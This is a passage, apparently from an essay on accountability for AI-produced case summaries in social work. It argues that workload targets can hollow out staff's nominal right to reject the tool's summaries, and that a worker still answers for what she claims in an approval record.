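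Staff can also have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. A social worker may be free to reject any summary, but if she can meet her manager's weekly visit target only by using the tool, rejecting a summary means missing the target. Her manager would have to lower the target whenever she wrote a record by hand.

When one of the four is missing, accountability should move to whoever failed to provide it. If Ruth's supervisor gives her eight minutes per summary, he answers for what she couldn't find in that time. She still answers for what she writes in the approval record, so running out of time before page 38 wouldn't excuse an entry claiming that she had read it.
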